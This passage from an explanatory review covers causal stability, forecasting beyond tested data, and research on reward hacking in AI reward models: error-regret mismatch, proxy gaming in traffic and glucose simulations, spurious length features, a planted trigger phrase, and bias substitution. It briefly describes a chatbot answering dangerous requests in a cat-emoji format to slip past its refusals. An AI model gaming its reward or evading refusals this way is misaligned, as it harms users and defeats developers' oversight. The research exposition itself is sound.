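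Nobody knows t or which symptom is stable, so Kostin and colleagues' procedure fits one model to the old data for each plausible set of predictors. It uses half of the new sample to discard models that look clearly worse than one fitted to the new data alone. It then uses the other half to form a weighted average of the remaining models, drop those whose predictions are far from the average, and repeat.

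The procedure needs on the order of 1/Δ new outcomes to choose between two models whose errors differ by Δ. Kostin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can choose reliably with far fewer. Strong shifts make Δ large, so a few outcomes are enough to identify an unstable model. In the skin cancer simulation, four outcomes were too few at medium shifts, and eight gave much smaller errors.

Kostin and colleagues also tested the procedure on a light tunnel, a physical device with a coloured light source, two polarising filters and several light sensors. Researchers can set 32 of its 41 variables, and they understand the physics well enough to know what causes what. The models had to predict the reading of one sensor without the filter angles, which therefore acted as hidden common causes. Kostin and colleagues trained the models on 10,000 records from each of three settings and tested them in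 a fourth, where an intervention elsewhere in the tunnel had caused a strong shift.

Ordinary regression on the old data had the largest error, followed by anchor regression and then ICP. With a small sample from the new setting, Kostin and colleagues' procedure had a low error. As the sample grew, it did better than picking the model that best fitted the new data. Stability thus improved prediction under conditions close to those of the theory, with a strong intervention that did not change the mechanism of the target sensor.

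A second test used photographs from inside the tunnel to predict the brightness of the light source. The three training settings differed only in the camera's aperture and shutter speed. Ordinary training and IRM produced very similar models, and both had large errors in the new setting. Kostin and colleagues attribute this partly to the lack of variety in the training data. In a third test, on gene activity in human cells, ICP rejected every set of predictors, probably because many unmeasured genes affect the measured ones. This left the researchers with no stable relationship to start from, so they gave their procedure all 512 possible sets.

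## Judging how far beyond the tested range the relationship can be pushed

Tests on policy changes and environments can only cover lever values that occur in the data. A causal relationship can pass all these tests and still give a badly wrong forecast when someone pushes the lever to a value nobody has tried.

### A line that fits the whole tested range

In a new example, schools have tried between 0 and 5 hours of supervised practice a week. Within that range, each hour adds 1 point to average skill. Nobody has tried more than 5 hours, but beyond that students would get tired, and each further hour would lower average skill by 2 points.

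| Hours of practice | Forecast from a line fitted to 0–5 hours | True skill | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 8 | −1 | 9 |
| 10 | 10 | −5 | 15 |

An optimiser is any person or program that picks the option with the best forecast. If the timetable has room for 10 hours, an optimiser that relies on the line will choose 10, and students will end up 5 points worse off than with no practice.

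Skill first rises and then falls as practice increases, and this curve stays the same however a school sets the hours. The researchers are right that practice causes skill, but they know only part of the curve.

The support of a dataset is the set of values it covers. With several levers, the support consists of combinations of settings. If schools have tried up to 5 hours of practice and up to 5 of homework, but never more than 5 in total, then 4 hours of each is outside the support, even though 4 hours of either is within the range tried. Twenty levers with two settings each have more than a million combinations, so most will be untested.

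### Why data alone can't settle it

*A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2021) proves that if the true curve could be any continuous function, no method can guarantee its performance outside the support. For any prediction rule and any size of error, some model fits the existing data perfectly and makes the rule's worst-case error exceed the best achievable by at least that much. This is true even if the researchers know the curve exactly within the support, because a continuous curve can match every record from 0 to 5 hours and then take any value at 10. More records from the same range would not rule it out.

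To forecast beyond the support, researchers have to limit the form of the curve. Christiansen and colleagues show that exact forecasts are possible if the curve's values on the support determine the rest of it. This is true of straight lines and of curves that continue in a straight line from the edge of the data. The paper's method assumes the second kind. In the school example, both assumptions give the wrong forecast of 10.

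Assuming a limit on how steep the relationship can be is a weaker assumption, and it gives a range instead of a single forecast. If skill never changes by more than 2 points per hour, then it is between 3 and 7 at 6 hours, and between −5 and 15 at 10 hours. With a maximum slope of K, the range at a distance δ from the tested range is 2Kδ wide. Christiansen and colleagues prove that the worst-case squared error then exceeds the best achievable by at most 4δ²K², provided the intervention cuts the lever's link with hidden causes. This bound is 16 at 6 hours and 400 at 10 hours.

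### Assumptions that extend the range

Other assumptions use information in the data that an ordinary regression ignores.

| Assumption | How far it reaches | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| The curve is a straight line, or continues as one | Any distance | A bend outside the tested range |
| The slope never exceeds K | Any distance, but the range of possible values keeps widening | A sudden drop |
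| Noise acts on the lever before a curve that only rises or only falls | As far as the noise reaches past the edge | A curve that turns, or noise added afterwards |
| The action has a linear effect on hidden variables, which also vary widely by themselves | Any distance | An action whose effect levels off |
| Interventions shift the means of hidden variables, and the shifts add up | Combinations and multiples of tested interventions | Interventions that interact |

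The third assumption is the basis of engression, a method that Shen and Meinshausen (2023) introduced. Suppose the timetable sets X hours of practice but each student does X + η, where η is an unrecorded personal deviation. A student timetabled for 5 hours who does 6 provides information about 6 hours of practice.

Suppose that skill always rises with practice and that the median deviation is 0. The median skill at each setting then gives the curve up to 5 hours. Suppose also that the median is 16 at 4 hours and that 16 is the 90th percentile of skill among students timetabled for 3 hours. A student at that percentile must have done 4 hours, so the 90th percentile of the deviations is 1 hour. The 90th percentile of skill among students timetabled for 5 hours is therefore the skill that 6 hours produces. Engression can use this information because it fits a neural network to the whole distribution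 of outcomes, whereas a regression that fits only the average discards it. If the noise were added to the outcome rather than to the hours of practice, as with marking errors, the spread of outcomes would provide no information about 6 hours.

Shen and Meinshausen trained engression on air-quality records, using the lowest quarter of readings for one pollutant, and then used it to predict a second pollutant at higher readings of the first. It predicted well for some distance beyond the training range before its predictions started to drift. Ordinary regressions with the same networks fitted the training range about as well, but their predictions scattered widely immediately outside it.

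In *Frugal, Flexible, Faithful*, Yang, Tarp and colleagues (2026) extend the method to causal effects with measured confounders and calculate how far beyond the tested range it works. If no deviation exceeds 2 hours, a tested range of 0 to 5 hours lets researchers recover the median effect up to 7 hours, but recovery isn't guaranteed beyond that.

The curve in the school example breaks the assumption because it rises and then falls, so a student timetabled for 5 hours who has a skill of 3 might have done 3 hours or 6. The records would still suggest that the curve has stopped rising, because with deviations of up to 2 hours, the most skilled students would score 5 whether they were timetabled for 3, 4 or 5 hours.

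Researchers can handle a curve that turns if they also know how many hours each student actually did. Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation*, study systems of this form:

Z := A + V

Y := ℓ(Z) + U

In the school example, A is the timetabled hours, Z the actual hours, V the student's own deviation from the timetable and ℓ the unknown curve. V and U may be related, because motivation can affect both. The researcher finds V by subtracting A from Z. Students with the same V are on average equally motivated, so if their timetables differ, differences in their skill reflect the hours they did. If actual hours vary widely enough, the researcher can trace the curve past its turning point and forecast the result of a 10-hour timetable as the average of ℓ(10 + V).

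Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that average skill at each timetable setting would not be enough for this. They also show how to recover an unmeasured Z from measurements that depend on it. Their guarantee requires V to have no upper or lower limit. In a real school, few students will do 10 hours when the timetable says 5, so the forecast would depend on a handful of unusual students. The paper's experiments use only simulated data.

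The last assumption in the table comes from research on genes. Biologists can switch off single genes but can't test every combination. In *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption*, von Kügelgen, Ketterer and colleagues (2025) assume that each intervention shifts the means of some hidden Gaussian variables, that these shifts add up, and that an unknown invertible function turns the hidden variables into measurements. If the tested interventions are varied enough, their effects determine the result of any linear combination of them.

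For example, suppose that switching off gene 1 shifts the hidden means by (1, 0), gene 2 by (0, 1) and gene 3 by (1, 1). After testing genes 1 and 2 separately, researchers can predict the effect of switching off both. Switching off gene 3 has the same effect, but they can't predict it because they have no data connecting gene 3 to the others. Doubling a tested dose also counts as a linear combination, but only because the model assumes that twice the dose shifts the means twice as far. On real gene data, the method did better than earlier deep-learning methods but only about as well as a linear version of itself.

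*Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a general criterion that covers results of this kind. Two models that agree on every tested condition can differ in how they label the hidden variables. They also agree on an untested condition exactly when the same relabelling matches that condition's effect on the hidden variables in one model to its effect in the other.

None of these assumptions can be fully checked inside the tested range, so it helps to know how much a forecast depends on them. Many forecasts are weighted averages of past outcomes, and Arbour, Parikh and colleagues (2026) use this in *Regularizing Extrapolation in Causal Inference*. If a school at 0 hours has a skill level of 0 and a school at 5 hours has a skill level of 5, a straight line forecasts skill at 10 hours as 2 × 5 − 1 × 0 = 10. The weight of −1 on the first school is a sign of extrapolation.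 If a researcher forbids negative weights, the highest possible forecast is 5. Arbour and colleagues penalise negative weights instead of forbidding them, and vary the penalty to see how much the forecast changes. Here it would range from 5 to 10, so half of the straight-line forecast comes from assuming that the line continues.

### What an optimiser adds

When someone chooses a value of the lever without looking at the forecasts, the forecast for that value may be too high or too low. An optimiser picks the value with the highest forecast, which may be high because the result would be good or because the forecast is too optimistic. Forecasts that are too low do less harm, since they only cause the optimiser to miss good options.

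Suppose a planner compares untested options that are all worth 0, and the forecasts have independent Gaussian errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. The highest of 10 forecasts will be about 4.6 on average, and the highest of 1,000 about 9.7. Although each forecast is unbiased, choosing the highest from a larger set overestimates the chosen option's value by more on average.

The errors that matter can also be too rare to notice. Suppose a reward model scores a chatbot's replies, which are worth 0 on average. The best reply is worth 8 and occurs once in 1,000 replies. One harmful reply is worth −10 and occurs once in 100,000, but the reward model scores it 10. All the other scores are correct. The average error is 20/100,000, or 0.0002, yet a chatbot trained only to maximise its score would always give the harmful reply.

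In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) call this an error-regret mismatch, where regret is how far the result falls short of the best possible. They prove that a low enough average error guarantees low regret. In the chatbot example, an average error below 0.00018 would be enough, because the harmful reply could not outscore the best one. But if the harmful reply were 100 times rarer, the error would have to be 100 times smaller. They also show that, for any fixed level of error, regret can still be high with some realistic sets of training data.

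In a blog post with the same title, Lukas Fluri (2025) gives the example of a chatbot that refuses dangerous requests in ordinary text but answers them with a cat emoji in place of every space. The training data for reward models will contain few such answers. Choosing that data more carefully might not solve the problem, because if there are 1,000 harmful styles with no overlap, at least one makes up no more than a thousandth of the data.

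These worst-case results show that a reward model with low average error could be dangerous to optimise, but not how often training produces one. Fluri acknowledges that deep learning often does better than the worst case.

### Staying close to a known policy

One response is to keep the optimiser close to behaviour already observed. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) study this in *Correlated Proxies* using a base policy, the system's behaviour before optimisation. In their traffic simulation, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journeys under ordinary driving. But self-driving cars trained to maximise average speed blocked the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway sped up while the cars on the ramps stopped.

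Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, and measure gains in standard deviations under that policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

where χ² measures how far the new policy departs from the base policy. To calculate it, divide how often the new policy reaches each outcome by how often the base policy does, average this ratio over the new policy's outcomes, and subtract 1. If the new policy does anything that the base policy never does, the theorem gives no guarantee.

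In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) derive the exact worst case among all true rewards with a given correlation to the proxy, and train the policy to do as well as possible in that case. In their experiments, this gave better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method.

To compare the two formulas, suppose r is 0.8 and the base policy's proxy scores are Gaussian. Training raises the average score by making high-scoring outcomes more common, without changing the spread.

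| Rise in average proxy score | True gain if the relationship is a straight line | Laidlaw and colleagues' lower bound | Liu and colleagues' worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | −0.31 | −0.30 |
| 2 | 1.6 | −2.99 | −2.63 |

A small rise guarantees some improvement, but a rise of 1.5 or more could leave the system worse than before. In the worst case for a rise of 1, the true reward increases with the score until the score is about 1.3 standard deviations above average, then falls faster and faster, much like the curve for practice.

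Staying close to the base policy also rules out good behaviour that the base policy rarely shows. Laidlaw and colleagues measured true reward, where higher is better, in three simulations of practical tasks.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no limit | Proxy, best limit | Trained on the true reward | Share of possible gain achieved with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 | 84% |
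| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 | 86% |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 | 21% |

The limit prevented disaster in all three tasks, but in the pandemic task it also prevented most of the possible improvement. These results somewhat overstate how well a limit would work in practice, because they use the type and strength of limit that gave the highest true reward, and a designer who has only the proxy could not identify that limit.

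What the limit applies to also matters. In the glucose task, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the base policy in every decision, yet patients' glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. The best result from limiting each decision was −73.4, slightly worse than the base policy's. The successful limit applied to the states that patients reached as well as to the doses.

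Fluri and colleagues found that error-regret mismatch can persist even with penalties for leaving the original policy. The chatbot example shows how this is compatible with Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee. Laidlaw and colleagues' formula implies a penalty of about 20 for always giving the harmful reply and 2 for always giving the best one. The penalised scores are −10 and 6, so always giving the best reply scores higher. But the size of the penalty depends on r, which is below 1 only because of the harmful reply. Someone who estimated r from 10,000 sampled replies would have a 90 per cent chance of never seeing that reply, in which case they would find a perfect correlation and apply no penalty. The guarantee therefore depends on an accurate estimate of r, and rare errors are easy to miss when estimating it.

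### Widening the range before using it

The safest way to use a lever at an untested value is to test it there first. Before timetabling 10 hours for everyone, the school could try 8 and 10 hours in a few classes, long enough for any tiredness to show. If it plans to change practice and homework together, the trial should include high values of both. Christiansen and colleagues see a similar benefit in rotating and cropping an image classifier's training photographs, which widens the range the data cover.

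If a wide trial is too risky, the school can move in steps. Suppose it believes skill can't fall by more than 2 points per hour and is willing to risk losing 1 point. The first step should be no more than half an hour. At 5.5 hours the line forecasts a skill of 5.5, but the true figure is 4. If skill has a standard deviation of 1 among students with the same hours, comparing 100 students at 5 hours with 100 at 5.5 would easily reveal the 1-point drop, since the difference has a standard error of only 0.14. Smaller steps risk less but are harder to evaluate, because halving the step halves the likely difference and so requires four times as many students.

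The school should write down its forecast before each step and wait for the system to settle before measuring the result. If skill falls short of the forecast by more than chance would explain, the school should stop and refit the curve. It should also compare each result with the original starting point, because several small interventions can add up to a change that people respond to differently. Moving in steps works well when the relationship bends gradually, but it gives little protection against a sudden collapse, or against harm that appears late or can't be undone.

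The school should also cap any optimiser in advance, at the highest tested value or one small step beyond it. With a cap of 5 hours, an optimiser that uses the faulty line chooses 5, which happens to be the true best. If several levers move together, the cap should also apply to their combinations. When the optimiser chooses the cap itself, the forecast is still rising where the data end, which is a reason to run a wider trial before raising the cap.

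## Building scoring rules and AI reward models on stable relationships

A school that sets the number of practice hours directly controls what changes. If it instead publishes a scoring rule and rewards high scores, the students choose what to change. They will look for the easiest way to raise their scores, which may not raise their skill. A company that trains a chatbot to score well with a reward model has the same problem, except that the training process finds the easiest way.

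### Gaming and improvement

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) modelled this as a game in which one party publishes a rule for classifying people, who then change their features in response. It defined gaming as using permitted methods to gain an unintended advantage, and looked for classification rules that stay accurate despite it. But some responses to a rule, such as studying harder, are welcome.

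Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, separated the two cases by their effect on the goal. A person with features x chooses the action a that maximises

f(x + a) − c(a; x)

where f is the score and c is the cost of the action. The improvement a rule produces is the average of the goal after everyone has responded, minus its average before. If this is positive, the rule encourages improvement, and otherwise it encourages gaming. Suppose a software company favours applicants who have contributed to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better programmers, the rule encourages improvement. If good programmers merely contribute more, applicants will contribute more without becoming any better.

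Miller and colleagues show that what a score should include depends on costs as well as on what causes the goal. They use a chain like the one from practice to skill to test score. In the school's version, students get a reward of 1 for each point they add to their score and nothing for practice. Let a be the change in practice and b the change in the score.

| Cost to the student | Change in practice | Change in score | Change in skill |
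|---|---|---|---|
| a² − ab + b²/2 (practice makes it easier to raise the score) | +1 | +2 | +2 |
| a²/2 + b²/2 (practice and test technique are unrelated) | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| a² + ab + b²/2 (test technique takes time from practice) | −1 | +2 | −2 |

Scores rise in all three cases, but skill rises only in the first. In the second case, the school could raise skill by 2 if it rewarded practice instead. A school therefore needs to know both what causes skill and what students can easily change.

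Miller and colleagues also prove that designing a rule that encourages improvement involves solving a causal inference problem. Suppose a method takes data and the effort people need to make each change, and either finds such a rule or reports that none exists. Someone could use it once to find which of two linked variables, A and B, causes the other. They would name B as the goal and specify that changing A takes no effort, while changing anything else takes too much effort to be worthwhile. If A causes B, some rule will raise B, so the method will find one. If B causes A, the method will report that no rule exists.

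The proof assumes that whenever one variable causes another, some change to the cause raises the average of the effect. This can fail if the cause affects only how much the other variable varies. Good incentives are still possible under the theorem, since experiments can reveal the direction of causation. But records alone may not reveal it, as with the reversed model of the school, in which scores cause skill.

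### Learning causes from how people respond

Changing a published rule can serve as an experiment when no other is available. In *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression*, Harris, Ngo and colleagues (2021) use the example of a university that predicts applicants' college grades from their school grades and their scores on the SAT, an admissions test. An applicant's family background affects all three, so an ordinary regression gives biased estimates of how school grades and SAT scores affect college grades.

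Suppose the university varies the weight on school grades at random between rounds of admissions. When the weight is higher, applicants work harder at school, and their average school grade rises by 0.2. If their college grades later rise by 0.1, each point of school grades adds 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 to college grades. If a higher weight on the SAT raises SAT scores by 40 points but leaves college grades unchanged, higher SAT scores have no effect on them. Applicants' backgrounds don't distort these comparisons because the university chose the weights at random. Two-stage least squares, a standard form of instrumental variables regression, does the same calculation for several features at once.

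Harris and colleagues tested the new method using data based on 1,000 real students, with background effects added and the true effect of the SAT set to zero. Ordinary regression wrongly found that 100 extra SAT points would raise the college grade average by about 0.05. The error in the new method's estimates shrank toward zero, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of applicants.

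The method requires the rule to affect the outcome only through the recorded features. This requirement could fail in car insurance, where drivers may respond to a pricing rule by becoming safer in ways nobody records. It could also fail in admissions if a new rule attracts different applicants. Harris and colleagues assume that effects are linear, that applicants know the rule and respond rationally, and that applicants' costs rise with the square of their effort. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) adds that methods of this kind work only for regression, which predicts a quantity, and not for yes-or-no classification.

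Harris and colleagues show that weighting features by their true effects treats applicants fairly, because nobody gains from being good at raising a feature that doesn't matter. But these weights may not be the best for a university that wants to raise college grades as much as possible. It should also consider how easily applicants can change each feature. If two features have equal effects but applicants can change only one of them, rewarding the other won't raise grades.

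### How reward models learn the wrong features

Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which one a person preferred. Under the standard Bradley-Terry model, the probability that someone prefers answer 1 is

σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

and r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. A difference of 1 means a 73 per cent chance, and a difference of 2 means 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Developers then use reinforcement learning to change the chatbot so that its answers get higher scores.

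This procedure does not separate people's reasons for choosing an answer from features that accompany those reasons. If accurate answers are usually longer, length predicts people's choices even when they care only about accuracy. A score that includes length then predicts choices well on similar answers, but training can raise the score by making answers longer without making them more accurate. People may also like long answers, or answers that agree with them. In that case the feature does cause their choices, and the problem is harder to correct.

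Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, list conditions under which recorded choices show what people would choose if given other answers. The recorded choice must be the one the person would make for that pair of texts. Nothing unrecorded may affect both which texts people see and which they prefer. Every combination of texts must have some chance of appearing. No dataset of ordinary language can meet the last condition, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar require only that the data include every combination of the features that matter.

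To test how much that weaker condition matters, they defined an answer's true reward as 1/4 truthfulness plus 3/4 instruction-following. They trained reward models on data with different correlations between the two features, then tested them on answers where the correlation was negative.

| Correlation in the training data | Accuracy on similar answers | Accuracy when the correlation is negative |
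|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on similar answers hardly changes, so an ordinary test would not reveal the problem. The correlation is 0.63 in UltraFeedback, the widely used dataset behind this experiment.

The condition about unrecorded influences can fail when people write their own prompts. For example, medical experts ask more technical questions than other users and prefer more technical answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar imitated this with two groups of raters, one judging helpfulness and the other harmlessness. When each group saw only its own kind of prompt, none of three reward models reached 55 per cent accuracy on the other kind, where guessing would give 50. Mixing the prompts helped all three models. A design that discouraged the model from encoding which group had rated an answer also helped,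 but Kobalczyk and van der Schaar regard such designs as limited. They recommend collecting data through targeted interventions that vary the features.

### What counts as an intervention or an environment

For a reward model, an intervention usually means editing one attribute of an answer, such as its accuracy or length, without changing the others. It can also mean editing the prompt. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) changes the demographic details in a prompt and requires the chatbot's conclusions, recommendations and tone to keep the same distribution, although the wording may differ.

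An environment is a source of answers or judgements, such as a group of raters or the chatbot that wrote the answers. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) assume that the relationship between an answer's real merits and its reward stays the same if someone replaces the raters or the chatbot, whereas correlations with length or formatting may change. This assumption could fail in the medical example, where experts and other users want different answers to the same question. Developers could check it by giving the same edited pairs to several groups of raters.

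### Penalising a named feature

If developers already suspect a feature, they can penalise the reward model for depending on it. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does this with maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two distributions. For length, the method sorts answers into groups from short to long and minimises

preference loss + λ × (sum of the distances between the groups' score distributions)

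where the preference loss is the usual Bradley-Terry training error, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A large λ pushes the scores of short and long answers towards the same distribution. The method works for any feature that developers can name and measure, but not for one they haven't thought of.

Making a reward model's scores independent of length can also introduce a bias against long answers, because it compares different answers rather than the same answer at different lengths. Suppose long answers really are better by 1 point on average. To give scores the same distribution at every length, the reward model must remove that point, so a long answer will score 1 point lower than an equally good short one.

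### Training on edited answers

CROME, a method from Srivastava and colleagues, trains a reward model without needing a list of irrelevant features. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists the attributes that should determine an answer's quality, such as accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites answers to make one attribute better or worse, and the reward model learns to score the better version higher.

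These edits are often fat-hand interventions, because an edit that makes an answer clearer may also make it longer. CROME therefore also shows the reward model pairs of answers alongside an unrelated question, with the label "tie". An explanation of photosynthesis does not answer a question about mortgages, however long or well formatted it is, so the two answers should score the same. For each of these pairs, training adds the loss

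−½[log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]

where d is the difference between the scores. The loss is smallest, at 0.69, when d is 0, and rises to 1.13 when d is 2.

Srivastava and colleagues used RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. The table gives results for reward models built on Gemma-2-9B that compare two answers directly. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons.

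| RewardBench category | Ordinary training | RRM | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy chat | 97.9% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| Difficult chat | 63.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| Safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| Reasoning | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| Average | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |

With Bradley-Terry reward models, which score each answer separately, CROME's average lead over RRM was only 2 points, and it did worse on difficult chat. But when the researchers altered the test pairs without changing their meaning, for example by paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text, CROME beat the other methods on 21 of 23 such changes, none of which were in its training.

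CROME also did better at choosing from a chatbot's own answers. When each reward model picked the best of 4 answers, a GPT-4 judge preferred CROME's choice 28 per cent of the time and the ordinary model's 14 per cent, and the rest were ties. With 32 answers, the figures were 45 and 22 per cent. CROME's lead grew with the number of answers, which is encouraging because stronger selection usually exposes more errors in a reward model. But the GPT-4 judge may have its own biases.

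Srivastava and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting, the error in the learned reward depends mainly on the number of relevant attributes and grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant ones. The proof assumes that edits are perfect and that relevant attributes do not affect irrelevant ones, so it does not cover cases where making an answer clearer also makes it longer. The tie pairs address such cases, and every version of CROME with any kind of tie pair was more robust than the version with none.

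### Separating causes inside the model

A method called CausalRM tries to find the irrelevant features during training. A language model turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, which Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, split into a causal part and a non-causal part. Only the causal part determines the score. A second predictor tries to guess people's choices from the non-causal part, and the rest of the model trains to make it fail. The full objective is to minimise

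preference loss + λ₁ × (information in the causal part) + λ₂ × (reconstruction error) + λ₃ × (information in the non-causal part) − λ₄ × (loss of the second predictor)

The reconstruction error is how badly the two parts together reproduce the original numbers. Including it stops the model from simply throwing information away.

On familiar maths problems, CausalRM scored the preferred answer higher 70.1 per cent of the time, compared with 67.9 per cent for an ordinary reward model. On unfamiliar ones, the figures were 85.6 and 83.0 per cent. The gain over the ordinary model was larger after reinforcement learning. A chatbot trained with CausalRM solved 74.0 per cent of the familiar problems, compared with 67.8 per cent for one trained with the ordinary model and 72.5 per cent for one trained with the best rival.

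Yang and colleagues also planted a misleading feature. In the training data, they put the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 80 per cent of preferred answers and 20 per cent of rejected ones. In the test data, they put it in front of 30 per cent of both. Compared with training on clean data, accuracy fell by 11.4 points for the ordinary reward model and 1.7 points for CausalRM.

It isn't obvious why this worked, because the objective seems to push the planted phrase into the causal part. The phrase predicts people's choices in the training data, so the second predictor should drive it out of the non-causal part, and the reconstruction term discourages the model from discarding it. Training on one collection of choices can't in general show which predictors are causes, as the reversed model of the school illustrates. The experiment is good evidence that CausalRM resists this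 phrase, but the objective can't guarantee that the "causal part" contains only causes.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, use information about the prompt instead. They train a decoder to work out the prompt from an answer, using 20,000 prompts with four answers each. The four answers differ in style but respond to the same request, so the decoder should learn to ignore style. Its error, s, measures how poorly an answer reflects the prompt. Training replaces the usual difference in scores with

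(r₁ − r₂) + k(s₁ − s₂)

which in theory gives a reward equal to the ordinary one minus k times s.

In 87.7 per cent of comparisons, the decoder had a smaller error on the original answer than on a longer or more flattering rewrite. But it did no better than chance at identifying which of two answers people had preferred, so s measures something other than approval. Adding s to a 9-billion-parameter reward model raised accuracy on RewardBench from 83.2 to 86.8 per cent. In pairs with the same content but different lengths, the ordinary model's choices split about 75 to 25 by length, compared with 52 to 48 for the new model.

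With the method, accuracy on safety questions fell from 89.7 to 88.2 per cent, and from 83.2 to 79.1 per cent in a smaller model. A good answer to a dangerous request is often a refusal, which the decoder treats as off-topic. Lu and colleagues switch off the adjustment for the most extreme cases, about 7 per cent of the training data. They also warn that the method may reward answers that are on topic but false.

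### Removing one bias can strengthen another

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein et al., 2026) argues that removing a feature from a reward does not remove the pressure to raise the score, so training may exploit a correlated feature instead. To detect this, the paper compares the chatbots that result from the original and corrected rewards. It measures the change in average true reward, ΔJ, and the change in the average of each irrelevant feature that developers did not target, Δⱼ. Bias substitution occurs when at least one of these features changes (Δⱼ ≠ 0) and the average true reward does not increase (ΔJ ≤ 0).

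In a simple example, a reward model adds up an answer's quality, length and confidence, but only quality matters. Across the original chatbot's answers, each feature is Gaussian with variance 1, and quality and confidence are uncorrelated. Training penalizes departures from the original chatbot, with the penalty's strength set so that each feature's average rises by the sum of its covariances with the three rewarded features. If developers remove length from the reward, the average length after training is 1 lower than it would have been. The average of each other feature is lower by its covariance with length, or higher if that covariance is negative.

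| Covariance of length with quality | Covariance of length with confidence | Change in quality | Change in confidence | Lamparth and colleagues' term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | Successful mitigation |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Bias substitution |
| +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | Overcorrection |

In the third row, the chatbot's longer answers are better and contain more hedging. Once length is removed from the reward, training produces answers that are shorter, more confident and worse, even though the weight on confidence hasn't changed.

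Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of answers. That test would give the same result in all four rows, because the rows differ only in how the chatbot's own answers vary. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no measure based only on a fixed collection can distinguish the four outcomes, even if the testers know the true reward of every answer in it. Testers can distinguish them using answers from the two trained chatbots, provided they can measure true reward and all the irrelevant features.

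The researchers demonstrated bias substitution by training a small chatbot, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with three strengths of length penalty (including zero) and four runs at each strength.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens (words or parts of words) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer comes with more confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
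| Open-ended factual questions answered correctly | 56% | 41% |

Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the changes. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a test using only those questions would have missed the damage. However, the experiment does not show that higher confidence caused the fall in accuracy, because shorter answers may leave less room to work out a fact. The experiment also covers only one small chatbot and one reward model.

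Agreement with the user is another feature that could replace length. Among 14,375 answers that eight language models gave to people describing their own bad behaviour, those that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty might therefore encourage flattery, but flattery did not change significantly in the training experiment.

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested published corrections, including one that adjusts scores for length after training. Across all prompts, it cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt in a standard chat test, the four strongest reward models now gave shorter answers higher scores, and in three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before the correction. Accuracy also fell by 3.6 points when one corrected reward model was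 used to choose among answers to maths problems.

Lamparth and colleagues examined 30 published works on correcting such biases and found none that reported enough to show it had removed a bias instead of moving it. Five showed true reward falling in at least one setting, two of them only when re-tested. Twelve others showed true reward rising in the trained chatbot but did not report enough about other irrelevant features. The benchmark scores therefore leave open whether the methods work. The tests of CausalRM for length and for the planted phrase have the same limitation, because they used fixed sets of answers.

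Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward model to choose among a chatbot's answers, or to train a chatbot briefly, and repeating this with at least two different chatbots. Developers should then report changes in length, confidence and flattery along with correctness. This can rule out substitution only among the features they measure. If they don't measure how often the chatbot invents references, training could increase the rate without their noticing.

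### Approval and the goal

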